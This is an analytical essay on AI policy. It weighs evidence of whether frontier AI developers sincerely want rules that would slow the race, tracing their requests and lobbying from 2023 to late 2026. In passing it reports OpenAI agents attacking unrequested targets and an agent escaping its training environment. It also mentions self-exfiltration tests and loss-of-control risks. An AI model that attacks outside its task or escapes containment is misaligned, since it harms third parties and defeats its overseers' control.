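
Seven features of a company's position are useful evidence about its sincerity because each widens the gap between how often sincere and insincere companies would take that position.

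| Feature | Stronger evidence | Weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Specific text | A bill or a treaty clause | A principle such as "global oversight" |
| Near date | A vote within months | No date |
| Real chance of passage | A close vote that the company could affect | A bill that will fail anyway or has already passed |
| Cost to the speaker | Slower training or a power to block its models | Practices it already follows |
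| Coverage of its own products | Its most capable models | Only its rivals' models |
| Public and private agreement | Lobbyists make the same request as the chief executive | Lobbyists ask for less, or for the opposite |
| Money spent | Spending to pass the rule | Spending to defeat it or its supporters |

Support for specific text reveals more than a general endorsement, which lets a company choose later which version to accept. Leicht divides pacing into limits on inputs such as computing power, safety standards that developers must meet before going further, and limits on the speed of progress itself. These would affect companies differently. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that Meta might move computing power from research to running its products, and cynics, Leicht remarks, might note that Meta is better at deploying mediocre products than at making breakthroughs. On that view, Meta would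 give up less than a rival whose strength is research, so the same proposal would be weaker evidence of sincere concern about a race if it came from Meta.

A near date helps because companies change. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that standard models of signaling assume the sender's aims stay fixed, when both the people in charge and their aims can change. They also warn that a signal sent today may mean little once the sender is much more powerful. Both problems apply to companies. A laboratory that welcomes a limit on the speed of AI development while it is behind may no longer want one once it leads, and its present chief executive may be gone by then.

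The company also has to state its position before the decision is made. Meta called SB 53, an AI transparency bill, a step in the right direction after California's legislature had passed it, according to *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025). By then, Meta's approval could do little to help the bill pass.

Coverage can be hard to judge. In its 2026 paper on industrial policy, OpenAI acknowledged that some models may need "stronger controls" while less powerful systems flourish. Tech Policy Press' *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* objects that this suits a company that wants to control the frontier. But a threshold that covers the most capable models would also cover OpenAI's own, which counts in the company's favor. Whether such a rule would harm OpenAI's rivals more is a separate question, part of the objection that regulation serves the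 companies that ask for it.

A company's lobbying spending is informative only if we know what the company lobbied for. A million dollars costs a sincere company and an insincere one the same, so the amount alone fails Spence's condition. But only a company that wants a rule has much reason to spend that much getting it passed. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying and OpenAI spent $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Those totals do not show what either company lobbied for or against.

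The hardest feature to check is whether a company's private lobbying matches its public statements. *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* gives its author's impression, based on public information, that companies oppose regulation more in private than in public. If that impression is right, outsiders who see only the public statements will tend to judge companies too generously.

Companies can also learn what observers look for. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) examines how easily a company can fake a signal and how the signal's meaning shifts once there are rewards for sending it. A company that knows critics are counting its endorsements of bills can endorse several that will never reach a vote. Faking support is riskier when a bill might pass, because the company would have to obey the new law.

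### False positives and false negatives

Observers can mistake an insincere company for a sincere one (a false positive) or a sincere company for an insincere one (a false negative). In the example, trusting every company that endorsed the agency would produce 70 false positives among the 100 insincere companies. Treating every company that opposed the bill as insincere would produce 40 false negatives among the 100 sincere ones.

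ExxonMobil's support for a carbon tax is a well-documented example of how stated support can be a false positive. In May 2021 Keith McCoy, a senior Exxon lobbyist, told an undercover Greenpeace activist on a video call that the company's public support for the tax was an "advocacy tool" and a "great talking point", according to Greenpeace's news outlet Unearthed. He expected no such tax because nobody would propose one "on all Americans", but supporting it gave Exxon an answer when people asked what the company supported. Exxon could safely support a costly policy that covered its own products because its lobbyist thought the policy had no chance of passing.

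An insincere company may also support a rule that could pass. It might expect the rule to hurt its competitors more, or it might back a mild law to prevent a harsher one. In *Bringing Power Back In*, a review of research on business and the welfare state, Paster uses the term "strategic preferences" for positions that businesses take under political constraints, as opposed to genuine ones. *The "Problem of Preferences"* (2012), a study of business groups and Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, argues that scholars often take such groups' stated preferences at face value. In *Business Power and Social Policy*, Hacker and Pierson warn against the related mistake of inferring that a group had influence because the outcome matched what it wanted. If a company opposes an AI bill and the bill fails, its opposition is evidence about its preferences, but somebody else may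 have defeated the bill.

The test gives a false negative when a sincere company opposes a bad or partial rule. A bill might define the models it covers by the computing power used to train them, and so miss a rival's equally capable model that took less. It might give a regulator broad powers but no technical staff. A company that wants the race to stop could oppose either bill as worthless or too burdensome, but an insincere company can raise the same objections.

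### Amendments and alternative texts

Amendments help distinguish sincere opponents from insincere ones, because a company that objects to a flaw in a bill should be able to describe the bill without it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 75% of sincere opponents and 25% of insincere opponents publish amendments that would win their support. If an opponent publishes such amendments, the probability that it is sincere rises from 32% to about 59%. If it publishes none, the probability falls to about 14%.

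Legislatures sometimes record this difference. *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* lists Anthropic's registered position on SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill, as "Support If Amended" and Google's as "Oppose Unless Amended". Meta registered "Concerns", which by itself doesn't commit a company to supporting any version. Anthropic ended up neutral on the final text.

How much a company's offer to amend a bill reveals depends on the amendment. A company can ask legislators to remove the penalty, exempt its own models or delay the rule until it no longer matters, and still describe itself as constructive. It can also propose a substitute that it knows will fail, such as a treaty in place of a state law when no treaty talks are under way. A principled opponent would propose text strong enough to restrain both its rivals and itself, submit it while legislators still had time to use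 it, and support the bill if they accepted its terms. Lobbying for the substitute after the original bill is dead is even better evidence, since an obstructive company would have little reason to spend money on it.

### Who speaks for a company

Real companies rarely have a single opinion, although this section has so far assumed that they do. After the Exxon video came out, chief executive Darren Woods apologized and insisted that the remarks did not reflect Exxon's positions, according to Axios' *Exxon lobbyists' unfiltered climate remarks caught on video by Greenpeace* (2021). An outsider then had to choose between the chief executive's public account and the one the lobbyist gave in what he thought was a private conversation. The lobbyist's account deserves more weight on the question of motive because he had only the person on the call to please, although he may have been boasting or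 misinformed.

A chief executive can commit a company in a way that its researchers cannot. The *Pacing the Frontier* letter of July 2026, which has more than 1,300 signatures according to IFP, a Washington think tank, is good evidence that many people who build frontier AI worry about the pace of its development. It is weaker evidence about their employers' views, because staff may sign to change a company policy they disagree with. A chief executive's signature creates a stronger expectation that the company's lobbyists will support the same position, because the chief executive can direct them.

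Trade associations let companies oppose a bill without being named as opponents. Groups representing Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft opposed New York's RAISE Act, a 2025 AI safety bill. An association may follow the majority of its members, or the members that care most, so its position is weak evidence about any one of them. A member can make its own position clear by dissenting in public. If it stays silent while its dues pay for the campaign, observers can reasonably count some of that opposition against it, particularly if it claims to favor regulation elsewhere.

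Founders' political donations are even harder to interpret. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife together gave $25 million to President Trump's political action committee, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. That was the couple's own money, and a president's supporters may care about many things besides AI. Anthropic itself committed $20 million to Public First Action, a committee that favors AI regulation, according to the marketing firm Winsome Marketing. That commitment is therefore better evidence of the company's position than a founder's gift of the same size would be. The best way to interpret a founder's gift is to look at what the recipient does with it. If the committee campaigns against legislators who wrote AI safety bills and the founder keeps giving, it becomes difficult to treat the money as unrelated to AI.

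## What developers have asked for, from an international agency to speed limits

Frontier developers have asked governments for licenses, inspectors, safety tests, waiting periods and limits on capability. Most of these requests came when no legislature had a bill that could make them law. The requests differ in whom the rule would bind, who would enforce it, what would trigger it, and whether the developer tied it to a bill or treaty. OpenAI was clearest about enforcement in 2023, while Anthropic's requests became more specific during 2026.

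### Licenses and an international agency in 2023

OpenAI's Sam Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, 2023. When Senator John Kennedy asked what rules he would write, Altman proposed "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the license away. He also wanted safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and audits by independent experts. Because the agency would have been American, it would have addressed concerns about racing domestic competitors but not foreign ones. Altman did not specify the capability threshold or link the proposal to a bill.

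Six days later, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed an international agency similar to the IAEA in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*. The agency would have authority over any effort above a threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power. They hoped that tracking computing power and energy use would make this workable, and suggested that companies first adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily and that individual countries then implement it. They also described two ways for the leading developers to coordinate. Major governments could set up a single project that many existing efforts would join, or everyone could agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year, with a new organization to back the agreement.

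OpenAI was therefore asking for a multilateral rule with an agency to enforce it, and for a speed limit more than three years before the idea became common. But it considered the risks of 2023 systems "commensurate with other Internet technologies" and excluded them, so the agency would not have regulated anything OpenAI was then selling. OpenAI did not suggest a rate of growth or any treaty text.

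They also used a form of the race argument to explain why OpenAI was building the technology. They argued that the cost of building superintelligence was falling every year and the number of builders was rising, so stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", which might fail anyway. The inspections they proposed would need some of the same surveillance, but only of projects above the threshold.

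Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, published its own licensing proposal on May 25, 2023. Its president, Brad Smith, wanted a new US agency to license the most capable models and the data centers that run them. Developers would notify the government before large training runs, assess the risks and test their models before release. Data-center operators would have to know who their customers were. Microsoft runs many data centers, so the rule would have covered its business as well as its competitors'. No bill then before Congress would have created the agency as Smith or Altman described it.

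In comments to the Commerce Department in June 2023, Google said it preferred a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement for domestic regulation to a single new AI agency. Existing regulators would oversee AI in their own fields, with technical guidance from a central standards body. Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind, told *The Guardian* in October 2023 that the world could start with an international body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses scientific evidence for governments. He thought it might later need a joint research center like CERN, the European physics laboratory, and eventually something like the IAEA. Only that last stage would be binding, and he gave no date for it.

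In July 2023, Dario Amodei testified before the same Senate subcommittee as Altman. He asked for a testing and auditing regime for new and more powerful models, a secure supply chain for AI chips, and more public money for measuring what models can do. The most immediate request of 2023 came in March, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter. It called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. Elon Musk signed the letter, and in July he announced his own AI company, xAI.

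Amodei wrote in September 2026 that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He compared studying alignment in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Someone with that view can still be a reluctant racer, since joint restraint is worthwhile only when the extra time is useful.

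### Altman's testimony in 2025

Altman testified in the Senate again on May 8, 2025, at a Commerce Committee hearing on how the United States could win the AI race. Senator Ted Cruz, the chairman, asked how harmful it would be to adopt a heavy-handed system of prior government approval like the European Union's. Altman said it would be "disastrous". He favored a single, light-touch federal framework over separate rules in fifty states.

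This looks like a reversal on domestic licensing. A license for the most capable models is a form of prior approval, and Altman had proposed one to the same chamber two years earlier. He could answer that Cruz was asking about broad, European-style regulation, while the agency he had proposed would have covered only efforts above a high threshold. But he did not make that distinction when it would have mattered most, and a senator listening to him would reasonably have concluded that OpenAI no longer wanted licensing.

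Altman did not withdraw his proposal for an IAEA-style agency, so he could consistently have held that rules should bind China too and that requiring approval only in the United States would just give China the lead. If that was his view, the international agency should have become his main request. At a hearing about beating China, he instead asked for computing infrastructure, energy and lighter rules, which someone who wanted to race would also ask for.

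Anthropic also began asking for less in the same period. By 2025 it was supporting transparency laws, which were weaker than the testing regime Amodei had described in 2023. Anthropic's reason, according to Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, was that nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, so an early law might impose useless paperwork and miss the real dangers. He drew on Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy, where he had seen requirements of little value take up most of the effort. His explanation is more developed than the one Altman gave for his change, but Anthropic still spent two years asking for rules that would not have slowed anybody down.

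### Mandatory tests and a power to block, June 2026

Both companies took up binding rules again in June 2026. OpenAI published first, with a framework for federal law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticized the framework for being far more detailed about preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, than about anything else. OpenAI had mostly left it to policymakers to decide the thresholds, the methods of measurement and the bodies that would assess models. If Congress had passed the framework as written, it could have freed OpenAI from state rules years before the vaguer parts restrained the company.

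Anthropic published its own framework eight days later, with Amodei's essay. He thought AI companies should now face something like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency that certifies aircraft in the United States. Any model above a threshold of computing power would have to undergo testing by a qualified third party for four dangers:

- help with cyberattacks
- help with biological weapons
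- loss of human control over the system
- automated research and development that could speed up the other three

The tests could be run by a government agency or by private evaluators that the government authorizes and inspects. If a model failed, the government could block or reverse its release. Amodei limited this power to the four dangers and wanted safeguards against political favoritism. He also wanted prompt reports of serious incidents and strong security for model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and that a thief could copy.

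That went further than President Trump's executive order on AI, which Amodei wanted to extend to mandatory testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic attached a legislative proposal and promised "substantial financial backing" for it. The request was more specific than earlier ones because it named an enforcer, a trigger and a penalty that would apply to Anthropic's own best models. But it was not a speed limit, since a developer whose models kept passing the tests could train the next one as fast as it liked.

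Abroad, Anthropic wanted a coalition of democracies that would share chips, deny them to adversaries and coordinate safety rules. Amodei hoped the whole world would eventually join, but if it did not, he wanted the coalition to be able to "contain and outcompete" repressive governments. This order of preferences resembles that of a racer who wants to keep its lead. China would slow down because it lacked chips, with no promise of American restraint in return.

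Anthropic had also published *When AI Builds Itself*, with internal data on how much of its research its models were doing. Anthropic asked companies to prepare for a coordinated slowdown that would begin when models started building their own successors, but it didn't say who would enforce the slowdown. In the policy essay, three months before he asked for a slowdown, Amodei wrote that future systems might be more like weapons-grade nuclear material than aircraft and might need harsher rules, but added that "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves."

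### The Pacing the Frontier letter

In the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, employees wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" and, to prepare for that, asked for "the technical and governance tools" to pace the whole frontier. The letter is not binding, and it sets no trigger or deadline and puts no body in charge.

Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reported that the number of signatures had grown to 1,224 the day after publication. He also reproduced Andrew Trask's count for the three companies with the most signatories. Trask took employee numbers from LinkedIn, so the percentages of employees who signed are approximate.

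| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4% |

Senior people signed at a much higher rate than these averages. At OpenAI they included the chief scientist and the chief research officer, Mark Chen. Three of Meta's senior researchers signed, including Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI. Mowshowitz found SpaceX, the owner of xAI, "conspicuously missing". Its employees may have disagreed with the letter or thought it unwise to sign, so their absence is weak evidence about what the company wanted.

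Two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, officially endorsed the letter. Anthropic supported it outright and cited its own research on recursive self-improvement. OpenAI wrote that "at some point in the future" AI might speed up its own development so much that the world would need to pace it, and said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Neither endorsement required the company to change its plans.

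The signatories' comments show that many different rules could fit the same sentence. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government became involved. Dean Ball of OpenAI thought an agreement could begin with only the United States and China. His colleague Jason Wolfe would first strengthen transparency at home, then build the capacity for international coordination that each side could verify. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thought people might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

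Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the letter asked for too little. Mowshowitz quoted his criticism clause by clause. Soares found the opening words, that a better future "is not guaranteed", a strange way to describe a technology that some experts give a 90% chance of destroying civilization. He wrote that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. In his view, "emerging risks" could mean today's security incidents or the replacement of humanity, so readers and signatories could each choose their own meaning. He doubted that security measures or oversight would do much against a system that was improving itself, and he called "pace" a weasel word. He would have asked for "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".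 He still called the letter progress and praised its clear request for help.

Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but defended the wording, arguing that "stop" would have driven away many of the people whose names gave the letter its force. He is probably right about the signatures, but this also means the letter doesn't show how many signatories would accept an actual slowdown. The policy researcher Tim Fist noted that it did not describe what form an intervention would take. An employee who wanted a treaty next year and one who thought a treaty would never be needed could both sign it honestly.

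The US-led forum that Altman proposed in the same month would go further than the letter because it could refuse to certify countries and companies. OpenAI's official endorsement committed the company only to helping develop the tools.

### The September agreement and the Security Council

On September 12, 2026, Amodei asked for an actual slowdown. He said he had changed his position since June partly because recursive self-improvement had made AI advance much faster since the summer. The other reason was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thought that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

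His plan had three steps. In the first, frontier developers would let in outside evaluators to check their safety practices. Anthropic committed to this alone and called on governments to require it of other developers. In the second, frontier developers in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with government help where competition law prevented this. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

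The developer's own obligations were clearest in the first step, which slows development least. For the second step, according to Parekh, Amodei was considering either a limit on the computing power that companies use to make models more capable or a block on any model that reached a capability threshold without safety and security to match. Amodei had not yet chosen between them.

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the heads of three rival laboratories replied to the essay within nine hours. Musk, who had not joined the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after it appeared. Altman wrote at 12:30 p.m., "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Hassabis, by then chair of Google DeepMind, wrote at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct and that "the details need working through". Microsoft's chief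 executive, Satya Nadella, also agreed, according to Parekh, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed.

None of the replies contained a rule. Altman announced a more costly decision in an interview released the same day, saying that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Musk's three-word reply is harder to judge, because endorsing a rival's essay was a real change for him but committed SpaceX to nothing. Berkowitz thought the industry might be trying to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms, with an election 51 days away and Senator Bernie Sanders pressing for a forced pause. The headline of ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) continued "Putting it into practice is harder".

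David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, proposed his own test that night by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means regulation shaped to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Sacks's test would misjudge reluctant racers, who would fail it just as willing racers would, because neither will slow down alone. A company that did slow down alone would show either unusual concern or a belief that it could withstand the delay.

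Amodei wrote that pacing within democracies could go no further than the American lead over China, because Chinese projects that had not slowed down would then pull ahead. According to Parekh, Amodei said in November that this lead was rarely more than six to twelve months. On those figures, pacing within democracies could add a year at most by itself. The "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September would require either China's agreement or export controls that lengthened the lead.

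On September 23, Altman and Amodei urged the UN Security Council to establish international safety standards and warned of loss of control, biological weapons and too much power in too few hands, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quoted Amodei as saying that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". Constantin reported that Altman wanted countries to adopt shared standards for frontier AI, and Open Magazine's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN* (2026) listed international testing standards among the proposals.

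The United States and China both hold vetoes on the council, so the two executives were addressing the governments whose agreement an effective treaty would need. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) described their appeal as a call for global cooperation. But shared testing standards would not remove the pressure to race, since a developer can pass a test and keep developing AI as fast as before.

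### Limits and a draft law, November 30, 2026

Amodei and OpenAI published new proposals a few hours apart on the same Monday. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman praised commercial competition for driving progress, giving people choice and keeping power from concentrating. They also proposed two principles: there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold (quoted in Downes, 2026).

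Constantin said the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew, and that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the common metric. Altman and Brockman argued that the rules had to be shared so that cautious laboratories would not fall behind, using the domestic race argument as a reason for restraint. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

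Downes, a Canadian researcher who writes on education and technology, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because a rising limit can still hold a company back if someone else decides when it rises. But OpenAI had not said who would decide. In 2023 it wanted an international authority that could inspect, audit and restrict deployment, but three and a half years later, with far more capable models, its main proposal on limits included no authority.

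Amodei presented his essay as an early outline of legislation for companies at or near the frontier. His five principles, which Parekh described in detail, would work as follows:

1. Developers would assess the risks whenever a frontier model began training or internal use, and they would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or third parties that they license, would test frontier models and could block a release or an internal training run.
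3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors do.
4. Developers would wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. A qualified agency would stop the training or deployment of any model that crossed a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety and security.

Amodei had now chosen capability thresholds over limits on computing power. According to Parekh, he did so because thresholds reward a company for making its models safer, whereas a computing limit only slows it down. Under thresholds, a company could avoid being slowed at all if its safety work kept up. Parekh also pointed out that the second and fifth principles together come close to a license to train, since an agency could stop a training run without showing imminent danger. In June, Amodei had wanted the power to cover only releases. Anthropic's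 request thus contained the most demanding form of licensing of any of these requests, three and a half years after Altman and Smith first asked for licenses.

The fourth principle would have the most direct effect on recursive self-improvement. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Suppose a laboratory finishes a better model every 120 days and would otherwise immediately use it to develop the next one. A 60-day wait would keep the newest model out of that work for half of each cycle, and a 90-day wait for three quarters. Progress would slow by less than those fractions because researchers could keep using the previous model, but the slowdown would grow as models did more of the research.

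Amodei wanted a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as also wanting companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they had obeyed the law. Those terms leave Anthropic more exposed to regulation and lawsuits than OpenAI's June framework would have left OpenAI, which counts in Anthropic's favor.

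But no bill yet contained the five principles. Mowshowitz read Amodei as endorsing only three bills by name, all on chips and export controls. These would hold back Chinese developers, so a company that cared only about winning would support them too. According to Parekh, Amodei intended his principles for other countries' laws as well as American ones, but they would be multilateral only if those countries passed them. He still called a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

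### Anthropic's waiting period and delayed training

Anthropic adopted some of its proposals before any law required them. Its 14-day wait applies to every new model that advances the frontier, but work on safety and security is exempt. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) described the wait as experimental, and Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen it.

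The company also delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei said it needed the time to secure its model weights and improve alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks a substantial sacrifice because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to Parekh, Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, after dozens had already moved. It had paused general releases of new frontier models until its systems for detecting misuse improved.

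These steps are better evidence than an essay because they took time and staff in a close race. The waiting period is the weakest of them. In the example of a new model every 120 days, the 14-day wait is about 12% of the cycle, and Anthropic can end the experiment whenever it likes. BNN Bloomberg took the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of pressure on laboratories from investors and competitors. A reluctant racer would do a little alone and ask for laws to require the rest, but a willing racer that wanted credit for a small sacrifice could do the same. Investors did not seem to mind the wait, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news.

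OpenAI also held back, pausing training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from its closed training environment. The pause came "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin quoted, and may have set OpenAI back as much as Anthropic's delay set Anthropic back. But it is weaker evidence of a wish to slow the race, because OpenAI had reason to stop and investigate the escape whatever it thought about its competitors.

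### Developers that asked for little, and the requests compared

Several developers asked for much less in public. Meta's researchers signed the July letter, but Mark Zuckerberg was not among the executives in Berkowitz's account of the September replies. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist in 2023, had argued against any regulation of AI research. Musk and Hassabis supported Amodei's plan but did not publish their own terms that day. Berkowitz saw no similar change of position in China, where DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are based.

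A company that never claims to race reluctantly is less open to a charge of inconsistency. Nvidia's Huang dissented openly, so his position is clearer than that of an executive who endorsed pacing in a sentence. A developer that says nothing might be content with the race, or might prefer to leave the subject to its government.

| Developer | Date | Request | Enforcer | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
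| OpenAI | May 2023 | Licenses at home, an IAEA-style agency, a possible yearly limit on capability growth | New US agency and an international authority | Clear powers, but no threshold, rate, bill or treaty |
| Microsoft | May 2023 | Licenses for advanced models and their data centers | New US agency | Duties listed, no bill |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | Testing and auditing of more powerful models | US government | General |
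| Google DeepMind | October 2023 | International bodies, built in stages | Eventually an IAEA-style agency | General, no dates |
| OpenAI | May 2025 | One light federal framework, no heavy prior approval | US government | General |
| OpenAI | June 2026 | Federal framework with preemption | Assessors still to be created | Detailed on preemption, vague on thresholds |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | Mandatory testing and a power to block releases | Government agency or authorized evaluators | Legislative proposal covering four dangers |
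| OpenAI and Anthropic | July 2026 | Tools for pacing, by endorsing the employees' letter | None | No trigger or deadline |
| OpenAI | July 2026 | Forum to certify countries, companies and standards | US-led forum | Outline |
| Anthropic | September 2026 | Evaluators, pacing among democracies, talks with authoritarian states | Governments, for most of it | Three steps, method of pacing undecided |
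| OpenAI, SpaceX, Google DeepMind, Microsoft | September 2026 | Agreement with Amodei's call for pacing | None | No terms |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | September 2026 | International safety standards, at the UN | None settled | General |
| OpenAI | November 2026 | Evolving limits on superintelligence | None | Two principles, no first limit |
| Anthropic | November 2026 | Five principles, including a wait of 60 to 90 days | Agency able to stop training | Outline of a law, no bill |
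| Meta | 2026 | None of its own in the July and September appeals, though staff signed the letter | None | None |
| Nvidia | September 2026 | Dissent from pacing | None | None |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI | September 2026 | No part in the September agreement | None | None |

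## What the same developers did when laws were proposed

Between 2024 and 2026, American legislators wrote bills that included parts of what the developers had asked for. The first were state bills, which required far less than licensing or international inspections. By December 2026 members of Congress had written bills close to the companies' most ambitious requests, though none had become law.

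### California's SB 1047

California considered SB 1047 in 2024, a year after Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for licensing. The bill would have required companies that spent more than $100 million on training runs to publish a safety plan and take reasonable care to prevent large-scale disasters. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, considers this very light-touch, because each company would have chosen its own precautions. The bill also ruled out private lawsuits and capped the penalties. After critics said it didn't make clear when an AI system had caused a disaster, its sponsors excluded cases in which a model had only produced information available elsewhere online.

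OpenAI wrote a letter opposing the bill. Google opposed it unless amended, Meta raised concerns, and Anthropic ended up neutral. Elon Musk of xAI supported the bill, but California's governor vetoed it.

OpenAI's opposition is hard to reconcile with its 2023 testimony. A company willing to apply for a license should have found it easy to accept a duty of reasonable care and a requirement to publish a plan. If OpenAI thought a state was the wrong body to write the rules, it had reason to press for a binding federal version, but the federal proposal it made in March 2025 was for voluntary review.

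Anthropic's neutrality is consistent with Amodei's later argument that early laws might miss the real dangers. SB 1047 was less likely to miss them than most bills because it let companies choose their own precautions. Musk's support is better evidence of concern than Anthropic's neutrality, since the bill had a real chance of becoming law and would have applied to any xAI model that cost enough to train.

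### Transparency laws in three states

California passed a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025. It requires large developers to disclose how they test their models and keep them safe, and to report critical safety incidents.

New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, that June. Bores, the bill's sponsor, wrote in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* that it required developers that spent more than $100 million on training their most capable models to publish a safety plan, follow it and disclose critical incidents. It also barred them from releasing a model that their own tests showed to carry an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. According to Salib, a catastrophe meant more than 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, and the state attorney general could sue for between $10 million and $30 million.

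Bores used the domestic race argument to defend the bill. In his example, a company that spends six months on safety testing loses customers to a rival that spends three. The first company then cuts its testing to three months for the next model, then to two, then to one. He thinks a minimum standard would stop this, and he says New York's cybersecurity rules did so for companies that handle consumer data. Wall Street firms did not leave the state when those rules were introduced.

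The comparison shows that an industry can tolerate a minimum standard. But RAISE would have limited competition over safety without ending it, because the bill did not specify how long or how thoroughly companies must test. A company could still gain an advantage by testing for only three months if it could defend that as reasonable.

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026. It is the only one of the three state laws to require outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

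Anthropic supported all three laws and takes some credit for their passage. It was the first major AI lab to endorse the Illinois bill, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. It also backed a bill in Massachusetts. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its state and local government relations, said the company looked for bills that would meaningfully raise the bar for the most capable systems.

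That support came early enough to matter, and the laws applied to Anthropic's own best models. But Anthropic gave up little by supporting them, because it already had a voluntary safety policy and none of the three laws limits how fast anyone can train models. The support shows that Anthropic was willing to let outsiders see more of its work, which a company racing willingly might also accept.

OpenAI described its approach to the states as "reverse federalism", in which states align their laws and Congress later builds on them. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, praised the California, New York and Illinois laws for moving the country toward a common baseline. He published this on July 15, after all three had passed, so the praise could no longer help them pass. A common baseline puts American rivals on an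 equal footing, and once the states agree on one, that can satisfy a developer that mainly wants predictable rules. A developer that wants the whole frontier to slow down also needs the baseline to keep rising.

Meta's approval of SB 53 also came too late to help it, and trade groups representing Google, Meta and Microsoft opposed RAISE.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Preemption can remove binding rules as well as create them. Its effect on the race depends on which federal duties replace the state ones.

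| Date | Proposal | State rules it would override | Federal duties in exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | OpenAI's proposal to the White House | Rules on the security of frontier models | Voluntary review |
| 2025 | Moratorium in a budget bill | State AI laws, for ten years | None |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a House draft | Laws specifically regulating AI development, for three years | Transparency and outside audits |
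| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, first version | Laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models | Safety frameworks, audits and incident reports |
| September 2026 | Draft by Senate negotiators | State AI laws | A duty of care and a government power to block models |
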